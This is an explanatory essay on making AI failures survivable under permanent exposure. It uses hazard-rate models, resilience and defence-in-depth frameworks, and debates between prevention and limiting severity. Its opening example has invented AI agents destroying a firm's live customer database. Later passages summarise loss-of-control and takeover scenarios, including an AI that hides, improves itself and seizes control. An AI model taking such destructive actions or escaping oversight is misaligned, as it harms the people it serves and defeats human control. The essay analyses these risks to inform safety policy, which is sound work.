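# Making AI failures survivable rather than rarer under permanent exposure

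## What it means for an AI failure to be survivable

AI systems sometimes do serious harm, through their own errors or because somebody misuses them. Most work on AI safety aims to make such failures rarer. Another approach is to assume that some will still happen and make sure those affected can recover, by limiting how far the damage spreads, keeping independent backups and avoiding single points of failure. A society can do both, but money and attention are scarce, and how it divides them matters more the longer the danger lasts.

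Aldmoor and Brackwell are two invented firms that book deliveries for small shops. Each uses an AI agent, a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks on the firm's computers without a person approving every step. When told to clear out old test data, each agent mistakes its firm's live customer database for a test copy and deletes it.

Aldmoor copies its database every night to a second storage company, protected by a password that the agent does not have. Its staff restore the copy by mid-afternoon, re-enter the morning's bookings from emails and apologise to some shops. Brackwell also copies its database every night, but it keeps the copy in the same storage account as the original, and the agent's command wipes the whole account. Brackwell no longer knows who its customers are or what they owe, and it closes within two months.

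Agents have deleted real databases, but using invented firms lets us vary only where the backup is kept. Suppose an agent makes this mistake about once every four years at each firm. The frequency of the failure, meaning how many failures of a given kind happen per year, is then 0.25 at both firms. The severity, meaning how much damage one failure does, is very different. A more careful agent that made the mistake every eight years would have halved Brackwell's frequency, but the firm would still have closed when the mistake happened. Moving the backup to another company would have left the frequency unchanged, but the firm would have lost an afternoon instead of closing.

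Policy documents often make a similar distinction in different terms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks AI risks by urgency, which depends partly on how often harm occurs, and separately by consequences, including how hard they are to reverse.

### Recoverable for whom?

A recoverable failure is one after which the affected system or society can regain both its essential functions and its ability to correct course. If a country restores electricity after a blackout only by handing the grid to an AI system that no official can override, it has regained an essential function but may have permanently lost its ability to correct course. A terminal failure is one from which no recovery is possible at the scale under discussion.

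Whether an AI failure is survivable depends on the scale at which it is judged. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether they are endurable or terminal for the people at risk. Even a severe disaster can be endurable. A world war with conventional weapons counts as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but may be terminal for many of the people and groups caught up in it. Terminal outcomes include permanent enslavement as well as death.

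An AI failure can be terminal at three scales. The first is a single organisation. Brackwell's failure was terminal for Brackwell, but its customers found another booking service and its country was not noticeably affected. The second is a sector or a country, where a banking system, a power grid or a government has to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI-generated malware that cripples a nation's financial systems. The third is humanity as a whole, where terminal failure means extinction or a permanent loss of the ability to steer the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

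Evidence about recovery at one of these scales does not always apply at another. Aldmoor recovered because the accident did not affect a second storage company, a working bank or the electricity supply. A country in trouble has fewer outsiders to rely on, though it can still borrow, import and ask for help, and humanity has no outsiders at all. A thousand successful database restorations would therefore be good evidence about firms, weaker evidence about national infrastructure, and almost no evidence about whether people could take back control from AI systems that had escaped it.

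That last possibility is called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. The mildest cases, called "deviation", can be contained fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The placements are rough because the paper uses economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, and it leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain. Still, the persistence axis captures a difference that a count of deaths or dollars misses, because two failures can do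 the same damage in their first week even if people can stop only one of them after that.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the distinction into probabilities. Severe disruption, on its account, does not amount to permanent loss so long as human existence, enough of civilisation's capacity and meaningful human agency remain preservable or recoverable. The risk of permanent loss then splits into two parts:

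P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The risk of permanent loss is the probability of a catastrophe times the probability that it causes permanent loss, plus the probability of permanent loss without a prior catastrophe. Prevention lowers the first probability, and making catastrophes survivable lowers the second. A plan for recovering from disasters may do nothing about the third.

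The formula also shows why survivability alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 10% and that one catastrophe in ten is permanent, so the risk of permanent loss by this route is 1%. A new safeguard then mostly stops the milder catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 4%, and one in five of those that remain is permanent, so the risk of permanent loss falls to 0.8%. But the share of catastrophes that humanity recovers from also falls, from 90% to 80%, and anyone who watched only that share would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made things worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns of this effect.

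### Does the danger ever end?

How much survivability matters depends a good deal on how long the danger lasts. Permanent exposure means that failure always remains possible, though its yearly probability may change. Well-informed people disagree about whether to assume it.

Capable AI models spread and can't be recalled, which is one reason to take permanent exposure seriously. A model's weights are the numbers it runs on, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts guided, points out that publication is irreversible because copies survive on private machines even after websites take the files down. The report puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best published ones. If that gap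 holds and developers keep publishing, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be free to download about a year later, with safeguards that a determined user can remove.

Training a model of a given ability has been getting cheaper too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. The paper also cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models by 2024, each with more computing power than GPT-3 used. GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, so these figures are little evidence of who can build a dangerous system now. But they suggest that many more firms will later be able to build what only a few can build this year, and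 that controlling every developer will get harder.

New systems also keep replacing old ones, and one version's safety record does not automatically carry over to the next. In a remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared a "perpetual safety device", one that guarantees every new iteration is as safe as the last, to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is a stretch, because physics forbids perpetual motion and he names no equivalent law for software in the remark. Still, nobody can currently offer such a guarantee. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

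Stix and colleagues doubt that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, would be enough to prevent a loss of control. They expect that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Even an aligned system can malfunction, so on their view the risk of a trigger never fully goes away, and preparedness means holding the vulnerability in "perennial suspension". *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different scenario, in which AI systems obey their owners, but the number of owners keeps growing until one of them tells a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Both arguments are theoretical, and Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to put a probability on any particular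 scenario.

The opposite assumption is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage" and thinks the odds of getting through it are good if people act decisively and carefully, with a "hugely better world on the other side". Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he has a stake in this view, but there are independent arguments for it.

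*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as a society stays vulnerable, as with asteroid strikes, from step risks, which spike around a single event. It treats the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as a step risk. In its account, either the transition ends in catastrophe, or the new system is safe and powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers. On this view, exposure is not permanent, and survival depends on that one transition going well.

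The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's list of reasons why the rate of existential catastrophe may approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation lasts that long. The list includes aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, cheap detection and sterilisation against disease, small local supply chains that can regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space that would outlast a disaster on Earth. Much of the list consists of ways to survive a shock, so even someone who expects the danger to end may expect it to end partly because the damage from disasters is limited.

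Nobody has shown which assumption is right. The hopeful one requires technologies that do not yet exist to work as intended and stay in decent hands, while the gloomier one requires every attempt at lasting safety to fall short over a very long time, which is also a strong claim. Permanent exposure is therefore at least possible, and a society that plans only for a short emergency is assuming it will not happen. Disaster is not certain even under permanent exposure, because the chance of surviving indefinitely can stay well above zero if the yearly probability of a terminal failure keeps falling fast enough.

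### Limiting the damage

Containment, one of the three main ways to limit severity, uses limits to stop a failure from spreading beyond a set boundary. For example, Aldmoor's agent was limited by a password it did not have.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a necessary function. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of backup power for hospitals.

The remaining method is to remove single points of failure, which are parts whose failure stops the whole system. Brackwell's two copies of its data looked redundant, but both were in the same storage account.

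All three are part of the broader idea of resilience. Bengio and colleagues consider a society resilient to general-purpose AI if its systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the shocks and harms that come with it. They group measures under those four verbs and take their examples from precedents that did not involve AI.

| Function | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
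|---|---|---|
| Resist: make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | Requiring more than a password to log in | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb: keep critical functions going during the shock | Dividing networks so that operators can isolate infected parts | Contact tracing and quarantine |
| Recover: restore normal function afterwards | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
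| Adapt: reduce vulnerability to later shocks | Reporting incidents to qualified bodies | Stronger international biosecurity rules |

Resilience in this sense covers more than limiting severity, because the first row includes making shocks less likely. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt to AI, and note that it has other meanings. Two people who call for more resilience may therefore want different things, so it helps to ask whether a given measure makes failures less frequent, less severe, or both.

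The general idea has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary for managing AI risk over the long term, particularly when prevention is difficult. But Bengio and colleagues found current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and for most measures there is little concrete evidence that they work against harms from AI. Research on natural disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and speed recovery when technological systems fail. This is encouraging for cyberattacks and epidemics, which resemble things societies have dealt with before, but it is weak evidence that such measures would work against failures at the scale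 of humanity.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the safety policies of companies building the most capable models concentrate on prevention, such as testing models before release, and neglect the ability to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha argues that even prevention that is around 99% reliable is unlikely to guarantee full containment in complex social and technical systems, but grants that prevention still matters most where humanity's survival is at stake.

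Money is part of the explanation. A firm that pays for spare capacity bears the whole cost, but the benefit is shared by everyone its failure would have harmed, so firms tend to buy too little. Bengio and colleagues record some new funding, though they judge known spending on resilience to be small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience.

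Spending on one system may also achieve little if the systems it depends on stay fragile. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because the roads and railways had not recovered and airline staff could not get to work.

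## How long-run survival depends on frequency and severity

The simplest model of long-run survival uses two numbers, the average number of failures per year (f) and the probability that a given failure is terminal (q). Their product, fq, is the hazard rate, which is the yearly rate of terminal failure among those that have survived so far. If a failure occurs every five years on average (f = 0.2) and one failure in twenty is terminal (q = 0.05), the hazard rate is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year.

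A hazard rate of 1% a year does not mean certain ruin within a century, because each year's risk falls only on those that got through the years before. To find the chance of surviving T years, cut the period into n short slices. The chance of a terminal failure in any one slice is about fqT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − fqT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

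P(surviving T years) = e^(−fqT)

where e is about 2.718. With f = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 years is e^(−1), or about 37%. Over 1,000 years it is e^(−10), about 0.005%, or one chance in 22,000.

If better prevention halves f to 0.1, the chance of surviving a century rises to 61% and the chance of surviving a millennium rises to 0.7%. Better containment that halved q to 0.025 would have the same effect in this model, because survival depends only on the product of f and q.

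Cutting f or q by the same proportion improves survival equally, but the two cuts may cost very different amounts. Brackwell, the booking firm that kept its backup in the same account as its data, had an agent that deleted the database once every four years on average (f = 0.25), and any deletion would end the firm (q = 1). Its chance of lasting ten years was therefore 8%. If moving the backup cut q to 0.04, that chance would rise to 90%. To reach 90% by prevention alone, Brackwell would need an agent that deleted the database only once a century.

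Halving f and halving q also lead to different numbers of failures, which the formula doesn't capture because it measures only whether the society survives to the end. In the example, a society that halves f can expect about ten failures a century, while one that halves q can still expect about twenty, most of them painful.

For the same reason, q is a cruder measure than severity. Damage can take any value, but q measures only how often it is too great to recover from. Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, derives the same formula from a model in which disasters of random size strike a population that regrows after each one. The result depends only on how often disasters strike and how likely each is to exceed the whole population, not on the rest of the size distribution. A safeguard that makes small failures less damaging may therefore leave q unchanged.

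Lowering f or q to a new fixed, nonzero value delays a society's failure but doesn't prevent it. To have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the society in the example would have to cut its hazard rate about a thousandfold, and even then it would almost certainly fail within a million years.

Nobody knows the real hazard rate from AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is a hazard rate of about 1% a year, close to the example. But Hubinger was giving a personal judgement about one decade, not a rate that holds indefinitely. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a good reason to use the formula to compare options rather than to forecast.

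Some people want to limit hazard rates by law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that hazards add up over time, so a company that stays at 1% a month for a year has a total hazard of 0.12 and an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. After five years at the cap, the chance would be 45%, and the total hazard would grow faster with several companies at the cap. A limit like this can make sense for a short transition, but under permanent exposure it would have to keep tightening.

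### A hazard rate that keeps falling

When the hazard rate changes over time, the exponent becomes the total hazard, H, which is the sum of the hazard over every moment of the period:

P(surviving) = e^(−H)

A society has some chance of surviving forever only if H, the hazard rate summed over all future time, is finite. If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and decays continuously at 2% a year, H is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even though failure remains possible every year.

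*Survival Strategies* (2008) does a similar sum year by year and expresses the answer as a finite number of "years at risk". If the risk falls by 2% a year, the number is 50, so an endless future is only as dangerous as 50 years at today's rate. Halving either f or q today would halve the total and raise the chance of surviving forever to 78%. Doubling the decline to 4% a year would have the same effect.

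A hazard rate can fall for all time and still not fall fast enough.

| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Constant at 0.5% a year | 61% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1/(100 + t) in year t: starts at 1%, halves by year 100, halves again by year 300 | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and decays at 2% a year towards a floor of 0.1% | 61% | 23% | 0 |
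| Starts at 1% and decays at 2% a year towards zero | 65% | 61% | 61% |

The rate on the third path falls towards zero, but each halving takes longer than the last, and the total grows without limit. The fourth path fails because its rate stops falling, even though it levels off at only a tenth of the starting rate. After a century, three of the five paths give nearly the same chance of survival, so a society that had lasted that long could infer little from its survival alone about which path it was on.

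"Forever" here excludes dangers unrelated to human activity. One estimate, which the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner cite, puts humanity's natural extinction rate below one in 870,000 a year, which is small enough to ignore over the periods in the table.

A fall in either f or q lowers the hazard rate. If each declines by 1% a year, the hazard rate declines by about 2%. If permanent exposure means that f never drops below some level, q has to keep shrinking for the hazard rate to keep falling. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows how little this can require in the ideal case. Its model is something that has a fixed chance of destruction in each period but can copy itself to other places. If the copies fail independently and the survivors quickly replace lost ones, everything is lost only when all the copies fail in the same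 period.

If each copy has a 10% chance of destruction every year, a single copy will probably be gone within seven years. But if one copy is kept for the first two years, two until year 8, three until year 26, and so on, with a copy added each time the elapsed time roughly triples, the chance of surviving forever is about 74%. This schedule requires only seven copies in year 1,000 and thirteen in year 1,000,000. Sandberg and Armstrong prove more generally that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time, provided it grows fast enough. They also expect that in practice the main danger would be an event that hits every copy at once, which extra copies would not protect against.

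The timing of a cut in the hazard rate also matters. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, a constant hazard rate makes the survival curve a straight downward line, and a cut makes the line less steep from that point on. Sandberg concludes that an early cut raises the chance of surviving to any later date more than an equal cut made later. A society with a hazard rate of 1% a year that halves it now has a 37% chance of surviving 200 years. If it waits a century before halving the rate, the chance is 22%, and it would have to eliminate the hazard for the whole second century to get back to 37%.

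A one-off danger, such as the creation of the first superintelligence on some accounts, appears as a vertical drop in the survival curve. A 20% risk of this kind multiplies all later survival chances by 0.8. The timing of the drop does not affect the chance of surviving to a distant date, provided that its size and the hazard afterwards stay the same. If the transition would also lower the yearly hazard, as people who hope for a protective superintelligence expect, an earlier transition is better unless haste makes it riskier.

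An estimated hazard rate can fall even when nothing has become safer. Suppose people think it equally likely that the true annual rate is a constant 1% or a constant 0.01%. Their average estimate today is about 0.5%. If they survive another 500 years, the true rate is almost certainly the lower one, and their average estimate will have dropped below 0.02%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns of the same illusion on the much shorter scale of a single task. AI agents seem to fail at a lower and lower rate as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce that pattern even if the rate within each task were constant.

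This uncertainty also changes the long-run odds. In the two-world example, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 45%, nearly all of it from the safer world. Using the average rate of 0.5% in the formula would give less than 1%.

### Would a richer society become safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) offer an economic reason why a hazard rate should fall. They begin with a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced technology is. If further progress does not bring the rate down towards zero fast enough, catastrophe is eventually certain. Stopping progress does not help, because it freezes the hazard rate at its present level, and any constant rate above zero is eventually fatal. They imagine a world thrown back to 1924, which might be safer than today's for a while but would face the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. After enough repetitions,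 one would presumably end in disaster.

They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. In this version, new technology always raises the danger if nobody responds to it. While the society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety because extra consumption is worth so much. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and the future it could lose is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality first grows and then shrinks as a country develops.

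Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, as in the last row of the table, and the society has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the third row, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is below 1, the rate levels off above zero.

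Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with γ set at 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. In it, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. With their numbers, the formula gives a long-run decline of only about 0.4% a year, so much of the danger lies centuries ahead.

The 65% is an illustration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's rate from a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and they chose some of the other values partly to make the graph clear. More important, the planner in the model always strikes the best available balance between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may fall well short of this. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so speeding up technology reduces the chance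 of long-run survival from above zero to zero. They also find that when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, faster growth can raise or lower the total risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad had criticised an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model ties the hazard rate directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it withstands the criticism. It still relies heavily on the assumption that wealth leads to safety. The abstract of the revised paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that, once some risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be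 high".

None of this favours prevention over survivability. The planner spends to lower the hazard rate, and in the model a given reduction has the same value whether it comes from a smaller f or a smaller q.

### Splitting the effort

For a real budget, the distinction has to come back in. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability p that a particular risk causes human extinction by some date, such as 2100, as a product:

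p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction, either by killing everyone or by preventing a long-term recovery. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, lowers e. Roughly, c corresponds to f, and g and e together correspond to q.

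Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose between the three factors by asking which one people can halve the most times. Halving any of them halves p, whereas the effect of a cut in percentage points depends on the other two factors. Suppose c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so that their product, p, is 2%. Cutting c by five percentage points lowers p only to 1.75%, while cutting e by five points lowers it to 1%. Comparing percentage points would therefore make e seem far more important, even though halving c to 20% would also lower p to 1%.

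A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve, so spending money to lower it may do little good. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100%, and it is unclear what anyone could do at the time to lower it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food supplies, which lowers e.

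Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk, because spending on any one layer has diminishing returns. As a made-up example, suppose the first £1 billion spent on any layer halves its factor in the overall risk, the second cuts what is left by a quarter, and the third by a tenth. Spending £3 billion on one layer leaves 34% of the original risk, while spending £1 billion on each leaves 12.5%. But if the total is only £1 billion, there may be nothing to gain from dividing it, and if halving the risk is cheaper at one layer than at the others, all the money should go there first. They accept this, and say that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

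Some layers of protection do little until they are nearly complete, so returns on spending do not always diminish from the first pound. A shelter that can feed people for half of a nuclear winter may save hardly anyone, and a quarantine that covers half the border may only delay an epidemic. Spreading a budget evenly over three such layers could leave all of them too weak.

Applying the rule also requires knowing how much effort each halving takes, but Gan notes that no one has measured how much hazard a given amount of AI safety research removes. In Gan's own scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most advanced model would have 57 times the permitted hazard if nobody did any safety research. Reaching the limit would take 5.8 halvings, each taking 2.9 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. These figures cover the overall hazard of permanently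 losing control of AI, so they don't show whether preventing an escape or containing one would achieve the next halving with less effort.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider one AI catastrophe, in which a system improves itself unexpectedly fast and wipes out humanity to stop anyone interfering with its goals. This disaster would become global in few steps, leaving little time to respond. An adversary trying to reach everyone can also anticipate the survivors' plans. If g and e are both close to 100% for such a system, their rule favours prevention. The later layers of defence can help more against an AI-assisted epidemic, which spreads step by step and may miss isolated communities. Splitting effort is therefore easier to justify across a mix of AI risks than for each risk separately.

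They admit that their analysis has two main limits. It does not cover how to divide money between different risks, such as asteroids and AI, and it leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also slow research on a treatment, in which case a better response would weaken resilience.

### What makes the levers equal

Behind the equality of f and q in the simple model stand four assumptions.

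The first assumption is independence, meaning that whether one failure is terminal has no bearing on whether the next one is. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that all of a society's defences share a hidden flaw, which makes every failure terminal, and a 95% chance that no failure is. Any given failure still has a 5% chance of being terminal, but the chance of surviving a century is now 95%, not 37%. Halving f hardly changes that chance, because the flawed society would still have its first failure within a decade or two. Halving the chance of a shared flaw raises the chance of survival to 97.5%.

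The model also leaves out learning from failures. If a society learns enough from each failure it survives to cut q by a tenth, then with a starting q of 0.05 its chance of surviving forever is about 60%. Halving f spreads the same failures over twice as many years and leaves the chance unchanged, while halving the starting q raises it to 78%. If the lessons come instead from research that continues between failures, halving f and halving the starting q help equally again, because rarer failures leave more time for research.

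A third assumption is that failures do no lasting damage, so that the twentieth finds the society as strong as the first did.

Finally, lowering f or q improves survival only if the other does not rise enough to cancel the gain. If people take more risks because they trust the backups, f may rise as q falls, and a doubling of f would cancel a halving of q. Similarly, a safeguard that stops only mild failures lowers f but raises q, so terminal failures happen as often as before.

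## The case for limiting severity first

In the simple model, halving the frequency of failures helps as much as halving the share that are terminal, so the reason for putting severity first has to come from outside the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They expect its largest effects to take decades, and they recommend resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks".

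The main rival policy is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, much as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a version that would direct AI chips to legitimate users, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and build safeguards into the models.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because the core techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls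 all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have little other protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spread defences across society. Their proposals include AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, better screening of orders for synthetic biology, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. But many of these measures make failures rarer rather than less severe. They are defending protection outside the AI model, which only partly overlaps with limiting severity.

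In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. If returns on each defence diminish, this neglect is a good reason to spend more on resilience now, but the reason weakens as resilience catches up with the other defences.

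### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about technology in general. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, his *Trial Without Error* (1979) contrasted anticipation, which tries to remove dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He later developed the contrast into a book, which described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007).

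Wildavsky objected to anticipation partly because possible dangers are endless, and whatever a society spends on guarding against all of them is not available when something else goes wrong. He also thought that heavy precaution favours large organisations, which can afford it, and that large organisations tend to respond to trouble in a uniform way. If that response is wrong for an unexpected danger, it may fail everywhere. He recommended relying on several energy sources. Solar power might prove vulnerable to a change in climate and nuclear power might prove too dangerous, but a country with both could adjust.

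*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviewed Wildavsky's book and explained when he would choose anticipation and when he would choose resilience. Anticipation is better if people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either, they should rely more on resilience, because a confident but mistaken precaution can do more harm than good. Many AI risks seem to fall into this second group, since experts disagree about what will go wrong and what would stop it.

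Short doubted that resilience is nearly always the better strategy. Wildavsky reasoned that because society had grown safer while new hazards kept appearing, the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement came from public-health monitoring, which governments might never have built under Wildavsky's preferred policies. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society with little attention to who would suffer from other people's experiments.

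Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. In the 1979 letter he called the choice a matter of balance, warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and said he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he again accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The clearest exception is in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They write that a society in that situation needs to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Wildavsky's theory therefore supports limiting the severity of recoverable failures well, but it doesn't justify waiting for an unrecoverable one.

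### Unforeseen causes and uncontrolled models

Limiting severity can work against causes nobody foresaw. Aldmoor, the booking firm that kept its backup with a second storage company, recovered after an AI agent deleted its database. The same backup would have saved it from a burglar, a fire or an angry employee. Aldmoor did not have to guess which of these would happen, whereas preventing all four would have taken four separate measures.

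This matters for AI because predictions about its social effects have been poor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives two examples. Most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should be ready to react to effects they cannot foresee.

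But no limit on severity works against every cause of failure. If a faulty agent slowly corrupted Aldmoor's bookings over several months, the nightly backup would copy the errors too. A stockpile of vaccines helps only against diseases someone anticipated. In arguing for redundancy, Wildavsky also assumed that backups fail independently, which Short considered critical, and an intelligent attacker can look for the backups first. General measures such as spare capacity and offline copies cover more surprises than specialised ones do, but they still depend on a guess about how far a failure can reach.

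Severity limits also keep working when dangerous models are widely available. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why controls on the models will not be enough. The first is that training is getting cheaper, which could eventually leave governments trying to supervise individual citizens.

Second, safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out, and users remove them or find ways around them. Models also leak. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

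Third, controls block good uses along with bad ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but also students and scientists trying to fight disease.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more "adaptation", their term for reducing the harm from AI abilities without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate these with a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access.

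| Stage | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt | Hiding staff names and contact details |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to succeed, or limits the first harm | Training staff, and letting very few of them open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Reduces the damage that follows a successful attack | Keeping false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files mislead the thief |

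Avoidance, defence and remedy can all help even if every criminal has the same AI model. Remedy limits severity, avoidance lowers frequency, and defence can do either. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to generate ideas and do not claim that any particular measure works.

Widespread access also means that severity limits must be stronger. If ten times as many people can attempt something dangerous, f may rise tenfold and cancel a tenfold cut in q. A severity limit can therefore remain useful when models are freely available but still be too weak.

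Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of computer security. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided human have been free for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But for a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put under-defended hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. The precedent is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a website can be restored the next day, while a similar period of weak defence against a pandemic might kill millions.

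Some people who want to rely mainly on resilience accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages for the same reason. Controls on models are therefore useful even in a strategy based mainly on resilience, because they give society time to build it.

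### What a drill can prove

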